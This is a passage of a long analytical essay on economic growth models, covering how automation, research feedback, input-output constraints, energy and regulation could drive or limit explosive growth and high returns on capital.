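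The rates of technical progress come from outside in the main version of the model, so faster growth doesn't speed them up. In a variant, Hanson let technology improve with experience. General technology rises as the power φ of all past output, and computer prices fall as the power ψ of all computers ever made. Steady growth is then

g = a_L n / (1 − a_K − φ − a_M/(1 − ψ))

With φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, the formula reproduces the familiar 16-year doubling time. When Hanson lowered a_L from 0.25 to 0.241, moving less than one percentage point of output from workers to machines, the doubling time fell to 13 months. In the main version, the same shift shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. Lowering a_L further, to 0.24, leaves no steady growth path, and growth accelerates without limit.

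The effect is so large because the denominator was already small, at about 0.09, and the shift removes almost all of it. But the result depends on attributing the entire fall in computer prices to experience in making computers. If experience explains only half of the fall, and the rest comes from research elsewhere, moving a_L to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only modestly, from 16 years to about 12. I take the variant as evidence that feedback can turn a small amount of automation into a large change in growth, but I give little weight to the 13-month figure.

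As in the main version, savers would require a high return because growth had already risen. At a doubling time of 13 months, savers with the preferences in the table would require a return of about 67%.

### When capital gets cheaper every year

A buyer of a computer loses money just by owning it. At a market return of 5%, the owner must earn 5% a year on the computer's price to match other investments, plus 34.7% to make up for the fall in that price. Hanson's condition for the yearly yield of a computer is

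yield = (r + p) × price

which comes to about 40% of the current price each year. A firm that pays $1,000 for a computer needs it to bring in about $340 over the first year, since the price is falling all the while. A 40% yield on computers is therefore compatible with a 5% return on general capital, and someone who took such yields as a sign that explosive growth had begun would be wrong.

The same condition determines when machines replace workers. A machine worker that costs $100,000 has to do about $40,000 worth of work a year if the market return is 5%. If the return rises to 48%, the machine has to do $83,000 worth. A higher return therefore delays automation by only two years, because falling prices make up the difference in that time.

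Falling prices also make it harder to say how fast an economy grows. In Hanson's model, the stock of computers grows at 39% a year even before machines replace any workers, while output grows at 4.3% and savers require a return of 7.3%. This is the combination of explosive technical growth and slow economic growth that Clemmensen describes, and it lasts as long as computers remain a small part of the economy.

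### When only machines are made by machines

The combination is possible on a larger scale if machines can make machines without human labor but consumer goods still need people. In this case, described earlier from Trammell and Korinek, consumption grows at only α times g_K, where α is the capital share in consumer goods, again one third, and g_K is the growth rate of the stock of machines.

Machines then become steadily cheaper in terms of bread. Each extra machine in the bakeries adds less than the last, because the number of bakers does not rise, and the price of a machine falls at the rate (1 − α)g_K. An owner whose machines reproduce at a rate r_K therefore earns less than that in bread:

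r = r_K − (1 − α)g_K

By the Ramsey rule, savers want r = ρ + ηαg_K. Setting the two equal gives

g_K = (r_K − ρ) / (1 − α + ηα)

Suppose machines yield 60% a year measured in machines, the rate of time preference ρ is 2%, and the elasticity of marginal utility η is 1. The stock of machines then grows at 58% a year and consumption at 19%, while the price of machines relative to consumption falls at 39%. The return measured in consumption is 21%, which is the 60% yield minus the 39% fall in price.

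This growth is explosive by Davidson's definition, which concerns gross world product, but not when judged by living standards. Consumption doubles every three and a half years, which is about six times as fast as the world economy grows today but well short of 30% a year. Measured output would probably grow much faster, at about 54% a year, because national accounts weight the growth of each kind of good by its share of spending. About 97% of the machines in this economy are used to make machines, so investment accounts for roughly 90% of spending. For consumption itself to grow at 30%, machines would have to yield 92% in machines and 32% in bread.

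The 54% growth of output and the 21% return are in different units, so comparing them does not show that an economy can grow by reinvestment much faster than the return on its capital. Machines grow at 58% with a return of 60% measured in machines, and consumption grows at 19% with a return of 21% measured in consumption, so growth is below the return in both units. The high return causes the growth in this model, since the economy grows only because machines can reproduce.

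Trammell and Korinek consider this kind of growth technically possible but set it aside because it requires a special kind of production in consumer goods. If machines and workers complement each other more strongly in that production, consumption can grow only as fast as workers' productivity, however many machines accumulate. They also report that unfinished work on the supply chains of robots and computer equipment has found little evidence that an explosion of this kind is under way.

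### A fixed supply of land

If land is fixed and machines do all the work, the multiplier on technical progress described earlier still applies, because capital keeps pace with output:

g = g_A + αg, and therefore g = g_A/(1 − α)

Here α is the share of everything that people or machines can produce, including machine workers. With a land share of 5% and the resulting multiplier of 20, technology has to improve by only 1.5% a year for output to grow by 30%. With a land share of 10%, it has to improve by 3%. (Hanson's model had the same structure, with a reproducible share of 0.77 and a multiplier of a little over four.)

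Once again, no interest rate appears in the formula. Savers affect the return that accompanies growth, but not the growth rate itself. In the earlier example, with g_A at 1%, eventual growth of 20% and depreciation of 5%, people invested a fifth of output and the return was 114%. If they instead follow the Ramsey rule with Hanson's preferences, they invest 85% of output and the return settles at 23%. Even if they invested everything, the return would be about 19%, so no saving rate could bring it down to 5%.

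Savers greatly affect how long it takes to reach fast growth. Suppose machines have just become able to replace workers, capital is still worth 3.2 years of output, as it is in the United States, and people keep investing a fifth of what they produce. Output then grows at 2.2% a year at first. Technology raises the output of each machine by at most 1% a year, so growth takes more than a century to reach 10%. Savers who followed the Ramsey rule would bring growth close to 20% almost at once, but they would have to cut their consumption from 80% of output to about 15%.

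A sudden technical advance could make that sacrifice unnecessary. If machines became four times as productive, growth would jump to 20% with no change in the investment share, and the return would rise to 114%. So in this model, fast growth in the very long run doesn't have to be caused by a high return. Fast growth within a few decades requires either a sharp rise in what machines earn or an extraordinary willingness to save.

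Land may also be harder to replace than the formula assumes. If it were a strong complement to other inputs, its share of income would rise towards 100% as machines multiplied, and growth would stall. Trammell and Korinek do not expect this soon, because natural resources' share has not clearly risen and the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground.

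### Research that speeds up research

Clemmensen's idea was that technology would accelerate its own progress, and in all the models so far except the learning variant, technology improves at a constant rate. A standard way to add the feedback is to let research use capital, such as computers and laboratories, so that a richer economy does more of it:

Y ∝ AK^α and g_A ∝ A^(−β)K^ξ

The exponent ξ measures how much research speeds up when capital increases. If ξ is 0.5, four times as much capital doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the rate of progress that the same effort achieves. Capital grows in proportion to output, so it rises as A to the power 1/(1 − α). Putting that into the second formula gives

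g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Progress accelerates if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β, and technology, capital and output then reach infinity at a finite date.

With α at one third, a doubling of technology raises output and capital 2.8-fold. If ξ and β are both 1, the extra capital makes research 2.8 times as fast, but the greater difficulty of finding ideas halves that speed, so progress ends up 41% faster than before. If ξ is only 0.5 and β is still 1, the extra capital makes research only 1.7 times as fast before the same halving, and progress slows by 16%.

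Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, explains the condition through a feedback loop between technology and capital. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1/(1 − α)%, and 1% more capital eventually raises technology by ξ/β%. If the product of 1/(1 − α) and ξ/β is above one, each trip around the loop adds more than the last. Aghion, Jones and Jones had published the condition with an error in the proof, which Phil Trammell found and fixed. In December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave Jones a simpler proof that also covers depreciation. Depreciation doesn't change the condition because it removes a constant fraction of capital, while the feedback grows more than proportionally and eventually outweighs it.

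Historical data give a rough idea of ξ/β, on the assumption that machines could replace researchers completely and that more machines would help as much as more people did. The condition then says that ξ/β must exceed 1 − α. Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates:

| Research | ξ/β | Capital share needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The whole economy | about 1/3 | above 67% |
| The same, corrected for the falling average ability of researchers | about 3/5 | above 40% |
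| Efficiency of AI software | above 1 | any |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | any |

Capital's gross share in the United States is already 42 or 43%, so the second row, taken literally, implies that automating research alone would be enough for growth to accelerate. But the formula assumes that capital and labour are moderately good substitutes in ordinary production, and most evidence suggests they are worse ones. If so, accumulating capital has less effect, and ξ/β has to exceed one. Software and semiconductors meet even this condition, but the estimates attribute all of each field's progress to its own researchers, although each field also draws on discoveries made elsewhere.

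The condition does not determine when growth would become explosive. With ξ and β both at 1 and α at one third, technology that starts out improving at 1% a year reaches infinity after 200 years. If automated research raised the starting rate to 10%, it would take 20 years.

Even without lasting acceleration, automated research could produce a long burst of growth. By the estimates that Trammell and Korinek use, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The supply of chips has doubled about every ten months. If research effort kept growing that fast and ξ/β were one third, technical progress would eventually reach 28% a year. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American output, so it has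 a lot of room to rise, but it could not keep up that pace forever.

In all these cases, the return on capital accompanies growth rather than driving it. Saving in these models is usually a fixed share of output, so it does not depend on the return. But if growth goes to infinity, so does the return, as in the accelerating economy described earlier.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) also models explosive growth, but without any researchers. Machines in the model learn from the data that their use produces. With a fixed stock of capital, automation keeps slowing and people keep a long tail of tasks. When owners can reinvest, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if data has steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. This is because more capital produces more output and therefore more data, which makes each unit of capital more productive. Growth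 accelerates if output per unit of capital rises as even a small power of total output.

The households in *Data-Driven Automation* follow the Ramsey rule, so their consumption growth can rise without limit only if the market return does too. In this model, growth and the return raise each other. Internality is also low because producers share all data for free, so an investor whose machines generate useful data isn't paid for what others learn from it. The proof that growth rises without limit assumes that data never becomes obsolete, and it gives no timeline.

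### A singularity within six years

The models above have a single kind of technology, but progress in one field often speeds up another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI software researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these links between fields with an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. They fit a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

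*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) restates the theory in terms of feedback loops. In the research loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the economic loops, more capable AI raises output, which pays for chips and produces data. Each step in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage effect of a 1% change. The paper multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds up the results for all the loops. If the sum is greater than one, progress can accelerate without outside help.

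Their own estimate for September 2026 covers only the research loop. AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. The research loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration by itself, and the economic loops would have to supply the other 40%.

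This is consistent with the six-year simulation, which starts from fully automated software research, but it shows how much that simulation assumes. The 5% of automation elsewhere is a modest assumption, but a singularity in six years also requires chips, data and experiments to keep up with the software. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, people remain the bottleneck for a long time, and the webinar series Markus' Academy summarised their message as explosive growth with a 75-year delay.

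The condition for acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' model does not include the return on capital. They assume that computing power and data build up one for one with output, so the condition does not depend on people's willingness to invest. They add that "output" can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. A company whose sales grow tenfold can buy many more chips, and its research can accelerate for a while, without changing the return that general capital, such as a bakery or a railway, has to offer.

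### What could slow the feedback

In the models, research can go at any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Adding researchers, human or machine, speeds up research only to the extent that they can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results.

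The outcome then depends on how quickly the ability to divide research improves. If it grows at least as fast as the number of virtual researchers, the usual condition for acceleration holds. If it grows more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it grows more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research. Copies of one AI system can share code and results without training, which should help a great deal at the start. But they also share biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

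Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that under the common formula, in which technology increases at a rate proportional to a power of its level, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Other formulas avoid this. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the level, growth accelerates forever but the level is finite on every date.

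The kind of growth depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose each round takes a year, and the level doubles in the first year, triples in the second and so on. After ten years it is 40 million times as high, but still finite. If instead the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and even small equal gains add up to infinity. Software rounds might keep getting shorter, but chip plants and power stations take time to build. Ord's argument is therefore a strong objection to a literal singularity but hardly applies to growth of 30% a year, which requires neither infinite levels nor ever-shorter rounds.

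In one group of models, the return on capital holds growth down. An inventor earns profits only until someone invents something better, so faster technological progress makes those profits end sooner. Suppose an invention costs 100 and earns 20 in its first year, its profits then grow with the economy, and the market return is three percentage points above the growth rate. If the yearly risk of a better invention is 5%, the right to those profits is worth 20/(0.03 + 0.05), or 250, and inventors will pay the cost. If the risk is 20%, the right is worth only 87, which is too little to cover the cost. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this effect prevents explosive growth even though machines could do all the research. In one version by Aghion and colleagues, partial automation of research even lowers growth.

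The obstacle here is that the research has a high total return but a low private return, or in Hanson's terms a low internality. A government would remove this obstacle by paying for the research. A single company that owned the whole line of inventions might also do so, since it would lose less when a new invention displaced an old one.

Progress might also accelerate only in narrow fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from those that matter to the rest of the economy. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI might become superhuman at improving them while it still lacked the data to run a hospital or a building site. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster without total output growing any faster. Consumption would grow at about its usual pace, so savers would have no reason to demand a higher return than they do now, and a return on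 general capital of around 8% could persist during an explosion in AI research.

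## How high the return could be if machines did all the work

The return on general capital would be much higher than today's 8% if machines could do every job, including digging ore, building factories and making more machines. As a rough estimate, suppose capital is worth three years of output and its owners receive a third of each year's output. Each dollar of capital then earns about 11 cents a year before depreciation. If the owners had no workers to pay, and the machines that did the work cost nothing, they would receive all of the output, or 33 cents per dollar. Subtracting 5 cents for depreciation leaves 28 cents, so the economy could grow at 28% a year if the owners reinvested everything.

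Even if nothing were consumed, that is just short of explosive growth. But the calculation assumes that the economy keeps making today's mix of goods, and much of today's capital doesn't help produce more capital. Suppose half of output comes from homes, offices and shops, whose capital is worth five years of their output, and half comes from industries that make machines and buildings, whose capital is worth one year of theirs. The average is three years, as before. The economy would grow fastest by expanding the industrial half, where capital would earn 100% a year before depreciation if there were no wages.

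Landlords would then want a similar return. In this example, the yearly rent on a building would have to rise from 20% to 100% of its value, or nobody would build more. So a high return in a large enough group of industries spreads to nearly all capital, as Hanson's argument requires.

### What industries need from one another

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a far more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. He started from the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. He then added data on the equipment and structures each sector uses and how fast they wear out, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. Private capital came to about $27 trillion, and public roads, water systems and power companies brought the total to $34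 trillion. The total excludes software and research, which are part of general capital in Hanson's sense.

The tables show which machines and buildings every sector would need to grow at 100% a year, then the steel, electricity and other machines needed to make those, and so on down the supply chain. For most mixes of industries, these requirements don't match what the economy makes. There might be too little machinery and too much health care. But for one mix, every sector falls short by the same factor. This mix is called an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. With free labour the factor is 1.64, so growing at 100% a year would take 1.64 times as much as the economy produces. The fastest growth it can sustain is therefore 1/1.64, or 61% a year.

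By von Neumann's theorem, this is also the net return on capital when owners reinvest everything. The rates compound continuously, so growth at 61% raises output by 84% in a year. The usual threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is a continuous rate of 26%.

| What the calculation includes | Plants used as now | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% | 85% | 138% |
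| Cost of robots and computing | 56% | 79% | 126% |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 51% | 70% | 120% |
| Delays before new capital produces anything | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| Consumption (growth rate) | 23% | 32% | 57% |

Each row adds one element to the row above it. The first four rows give both the growth rate and the return. In the last row, owners consume part of their income, so growth falls below the return, which is the same as in the fourth row.

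The columns differ because most factories stand idle for much of the week. Emergency use means running them around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column allows no stops. Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between these two columns, since robots would maintain machines faster than human crews do, but furnaces would still have to cool.

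Paying for robots and computing has little effect on the return at Binder's central prices. At ten times those prices, the return at current use falls from 56% to 33%. In the row for more expensive mining, producing a given amount of ore, oil or gas takes twice as much capital. The delays are one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders use materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction.

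The fast-growing mix looks very unlike today's economy. At Binder's central prices, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The United States isn't an unusual case. With coarser data and free labour, Binder found rates from 39% in Germany to 68% in France, and 54% for the United States. (Britain and Ireland came out higher, but because of faults in their data.)

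### What consumption leaves for growth

For the last row of the table, Binder used the Ramsey rule in the form g = (r − ρ)/η. The results fit an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10% a year. People might well discount the future this heavily if they feared that war, political collapse or an AI catastrophe would destroy their savings. With these values, a return of 59% supports growth of 32% compounded continuously, or 38% a year. The 45% return at current plant use supports only 26% a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth. Reaching that threshold would need a return of at least 49%.

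So even a return near 60%, about seven times today's, clears the threshold by only a small margin. The margin would be wider if savers were less worried. At a return of 59%, Hanson's values (η = 1, ρ = 3%) give yearly growth of 75%, and an η of 2 with a discount rate of 1% gives 34%. Taxes would lower growth unless the government invested what it collected. If investors kept 81% of the yield, roughly the share American corporations keep now, growth with Binder's preferences would be 29%.

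Binder suspects that rivalry would matter more than household preferences. Two countries might start out equal, each able to grow at 80% a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second within two years.

A bigger reservation is that the return is much lower when measured in consumption if consumer goods and services still need people. In the case described earlier from Trammell and Korinek, a return of 59% measured in machines is only 31% measured in consumption. With the parameter values for savers in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the stock of machines then grows at 42% a year and consumption at 14%. Binder argues that the growth of the machine economy does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because factories don't need any. That is true of growth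 in machines, but a return near 60% by both measures requires machines that can do nearly all the work, in services as well as factories.

### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder's robot costs $30,000, works all 8,760 hours of the year and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The $30,000 price is a forecast. Most humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they contain much the same materials and parts as cars, and Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000. A $100,000 robot would pay for itself in four and a half months.

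Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, made a similar calculation for a $100,000 robot and a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. They assumed that the robot would do six times as much work as the person, partly because it could work around the clock and partly because an AI would direct it as well as the best workers direct themselves. On these assumptions, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

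They then lengthened the estimate to between one and two years, because the price of a robot today covers the use of an existing factory for a short time. Doubling the number of robots every few months would mean building new factories in weeks. When they removed the cost of human brainwork from the price, the estimate fell back to a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on comparing factories' output with their capital.

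Binder's estimate for computing starts with a server that has eight AI chips. It costs $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the data centre, and performs about 30 quadrillion operations a second. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that one quadrillion operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. A person works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so one server running all year could replace about 130 workers. At $70,000 each, their work is worth $9.1 million a year. Binder says the server would pay for itself in about a week, but these figures give 11 days for the server alone and 17 days with its share of the data centre.

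This calculation depends almost entirely on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If the brain takes a hundred times as much computing as he estimates, which is near the upper end of that range, a server replaces 1.3 workers and needs almost five years to pay for itself. The calculation also assumes software that can do everything a worker does. Such a server now rents for about $140,000 a year by Binder's figures, less than a sixtieth of what 130 workers would earn.

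A robot that paid for itself in six weeks would yield nearly 900% a year, but only the first robots would earn that much. As robots multiplied, their hourly earnings would fall until a robot was no better an investment than a steel mill. If general capital earned 59% and robots lasted about five years, a $30,000 robot would need to bring in only $2.70 an hour to match that return. In the main calculation, robots are just 1.4% of output, and the return depends mostly on the mills, machine tools and buildings that have to grow with them.

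High robot prices would still limit the return. If robots and computing cost ten times Binder's central estimates and plants are used as they are now, the return would be 33%, enough to support growth of about 17% a year before accounting for mining costs and delays.

### Other estimates of the same speed

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method is close to the rough calculation at the start. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Their paper gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip. If all that value went into more capital of the same kind, the stock would grow by 48% a year before depreciation, which they describe as doubling in about two years. They then shortened the doubling time to roughly a year or less, because automated plants would run day and night and AI might manage them two to four times as productively.

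This agrees well with Binder's figures, but the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, and both estimates use American data on what capital produces today. The agreement shows that the result depends little on how detailed the calculation is, but it doesn't show whether factories would work as well without people.

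Davidson and Hadshar also expect the return to start rising before robots replace manual workers. AI could watch workers through cameras and advise each of them, plan the work of whole factories, and free office workers for manual jobs. They guess that these changes together might raise physical output about tenfold. That estimate is very uncertain because it is the product of three rough guesses, but even doubling the output of existing machines would raise the gross return on capital from 13% to 26%.

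Later, as robots got cheaper to make, growth would speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles, based on how costs have fallen with experience in other industries. They use animals as a guide to the eventual limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how producers would change their methods, using known technology, if labour were cheap and capital scarce. They would do without offices and driver's cabs and build machines to last a few years instead of thirty. They might also go back to older methods. A steel mill of 1947 employed far more workers than a modern one but needed less capital per tonne, so it would be the better investment if robots did the work. The growth rate calculated from American tables on the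 assumption of free labour has more than halved since 1947, because industry replaced workers with machinery. Binder's central estimate after these changes is a return of 100–200% a year, although several adjustments extrapolate far beyond anything on record.

None of these returns would apply to the whole economy when machines could first do every job, because today's economy makes too few machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how the mix of output would change, using 71 sectors and holding household consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, taking 4.3 years to double at current plant use and 2.4 years at emergency use. If delays last half a year and 50% of output is saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. During this transition, a maker of machine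 tools would probably earn a return far above 59%, and the owner of a shopping centre far below it.

Investment in this transition could start small. In a simpler version of the model, 13% of American output goes into an automated sector that reinvests everything, and total output doubles in about five years. If only 0.1% goes in, doubling takes about twelve years. The difference is only about seven years because the sector's own growth soon exceeds the outside investment.

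The *GATE* model, built by the research group Epoch AI, also points to high returns, because its planner chooses to invest so much in AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, the best amount for 2025 was $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's output. The largest single commitment at the time, OpenAI's Stargate project, was $500 billion.

Epoch AI takes this gap as a sign that the world may be greatly underinvesting. The gap is also a reason to doubt the model, since investors who could earn such returns have a strong incentive to look for them. Epoch AI concedes that no single model can capture every bottleneck, but warns that adding bottlenecks until the results look moderate amounts to choosing the answer in advance.

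### Energy, ores and slow factories

Energy is the most serious physical limit in Binder's own figures. Roughly half of all recoverable oil is already gone. Building a second capital stock as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and an economy five times as large could not run on oil at all. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

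Alternatives to fossil fuels tie up more capital. With plants running at emergency rates and the cost of robots included, the return is 79% with today's mix of fuels, 50% if nuclear plants supply the power, and 45% with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at projected 2030 costs. The main table accounts for the switch away from fossil fuels only by doubling the capital needed in mining and fuel extraction, which lowers the return to 70%. If we use the solar figure instead and keep the same delays, the return is about 40% and yearly growth after consumption is about 22%. Four hours of storage also wouldn't last through a winter night. With present technology, a fully automated economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would probably grow very fast, but below the explosive threshold.

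The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that solar power could require far less capital. Today's silicon panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, largely because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder sketches a system of thin panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, all designed to last one year. It would produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. Even counting delays and the factories that make the parts, the energy supply would allow the economy to double in a little over two weeks. The design relies on parts that nobody yet makes at scale, especially a new type of solar cell made with perovskite, so it is evidence about what physics permits, not about the first years of an automated economy.

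Scarcer metals would lower the return less than scarcer oil and gas would. Mining is only about 1% of output, and iron, the metal a growing industrial economy needs most, is abundant. Copper has the tightest supply of the bulk metals. Miners worked ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now work ore with about 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne. There may be a barrier at about 0.1%, below which the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes at least a hundred times as much energy to extract. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took twenty times as much capital, the return would fall only from 79% to 75%, while the same increase for oil and gas would bring it down to 23%.

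One objection is that chip plants, which are extremely complex, take years to build and tune. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could make up for slow plants by starting more of them. He added that he had not looked into chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a broader sector. The tables cannot rule one out because they treat every dollar of output in a sector as interchangeable, and a chip factory cannot use an ordinary lathe in place of its most advanced equipment.

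Slow construction of any kind costs more when the return is high. At a return of 5%, a building that stands unfinished for a year costs its owner about 5% extra. At 60%, the owner gives up more than half the building's value. If capital produces new capital at a yearly rate a, and new capital takes T years to become useful, growth satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT)

With *a* at 79% and a delay of one year, growth is 49%. Doubling *a* raises growth only to 75%, because each month of delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster. Better machines therefore raise growth less and less unless builders also get faster. Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

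Building faster also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar expect very large cost penalties if factories have to be built in weeks. Neither they nor Binder can estimate those penalties from data, because nobody has tried to build that fast. The penalties would be small for an economy that doubled every two years, which is close to Binder's estimate after accounting for consumption, but probably prohibitive at first for one that doubled every two months.

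### Hammond's case for diminishing returns

All of these estimates assume that twice as much capital produces twice as much output. Samuel Hammond criticizes this assumption in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He points out that if α is even slightly below 1 in the AK model, growth from accumulation eventually dies out. In Hammond's view, explosive growth follows trivially once an economist assumes that α is not below 1.

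He is right about the very long run, but the return can take a long time to fall. Suppose capital initially earns 65% before depreciation and 60% after it. If α is 0.95, the net return is still 53% when the capital stock has grown tenfold and 41% when it has grown a thousandfold. With Binder's savers, explosive growth requires a net return of 49%, and the return stays above that until the capital stock is about 36 times its original size. If α is 0.8, the return falls below 49% when the capital stock is only two and a half times its original size. How long the return stays high enough therefore depends on how far α is below 1. Land and natural resources earn a small share of income today, which suggests an α of about 0.95, as long as that share does not rise.

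Hammond mainly criticizes the review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who argue that growth could accelerate without limit with an α as low as 0.68. They apply the earlier condition for automated research and assume that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.32%.

Hammond expects the 0.32 to shrink towards zero as ideas get harder to find. If it fell to 0.16, α would have to be at least 0.84. He also doubts that gains from scale in individual industries add up across an economy, since a better way to make pizza does little to help anyone make hamburgers.

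These points weigh against an economic singularity. They are much weaker objections to Binder's estimate, which involves only building more copies of existing plants, with no research or gains from scale.

Another of his examples, migrant labor in Qatar, does apply to the robots. Employers there can bring in migrant workers almost without limit, so one more worker is worth very little to them. An extra robot would also become worth very little if the number of robots grew while everything else stayed fixed, which is why a six-week payback cannot last. In the input-output calculation, however, the factories, mines and power stations grow along with the robots.

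### Permits and wants

Hammond also thinks present institutions could not survive growth anywhere near this fast. Erdil and Besiroglu cited China's decades of growth at around 10% a year as a precedent, but Hammond replies that China was catching up from a low base. He compares explosive growth at the frontier to a car that goes from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. Overriding every local objection to a mine or power line would mean violating property rights on a massive scale. In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu judged most objections to explosive growth unlikely to be decisive, but left the strength of regulation as one of the open questions.

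Permits can lower the return just by delaying construction. In Binder's calculation for emergency use, before any allowance for more expensive mining, lengthening the average delay for structures from six months to two years cuts the return from 66% to 48%. If people save as Binder assumes, that extra year and a half of waiting for approval would be enough by itself to keep growth just below 30%.

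Binder argues that outright bans would be hard to maintain because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state refused, its neighbours would collect the profits, and if the United States refused while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. This is a good argument that some country would go ahead, but it doesn't establish that the country could get the chips and machine tools it needed, or that world output would grow at 30% if only a small part of the world took part at first. In his introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is.

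A few jobs that only people can do, or that the law reserves for them, would not stop growth immediately. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone else could move into those jobs. At 32% a year, that would take about nine years. The calculation assumes that any worker could do any of the remaining jobs, which is optimistic if those jobs are for surgeons or electricians.

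Demand could also run out. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an economy in which most people have lost their wages and the owners of the machines already have all they want. Firms then cut production and investment, and output shrinks even though the economy could make far more than before. Hammond makes a related point about rich individuals such as the comedian Jay Leno, who owns more cars than he has time to use. People that close to what Ramsey called Bliss would invest little for the sake of later consumption, even at a return of 60%.

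Most people are far from that point. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At 32% a year, output would grow tenfold in about seven years. So satiety could end an explosion within a decade, but it would hardly prevent one, as long as the poor had some claim on what the machines made. Governments might keep investing even after people had all they wanted, because industrial capacity can be used to make weapons. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead can produce four times as many weapons as its rival.

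## When the return could become high

If machines could do every job, general capital might earn roughly 60% a year instead of 8%. In a 1998 essay, Hanson gave a date of about 2150 for very high returns. He got it by extending the trend in four saving fractions between 1750 and 1995, so it doesn't depend on machines replacing workers.

### The saving trend

In Hanson's model, the return becomes very high as s/i, the saving fraction divided by the internality, approaches 100%. His values for s/i rise from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995. Since 1825 they have risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace s/i would reach 100% about 160 years after 1995.

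Hanson calculated those fractions from growth rates. His equations make s equal to (g_c + n)/R and R equal to r/i, so

s/i = (g_c + n)/r = (g_c + n)/(ρ + ηg_c)

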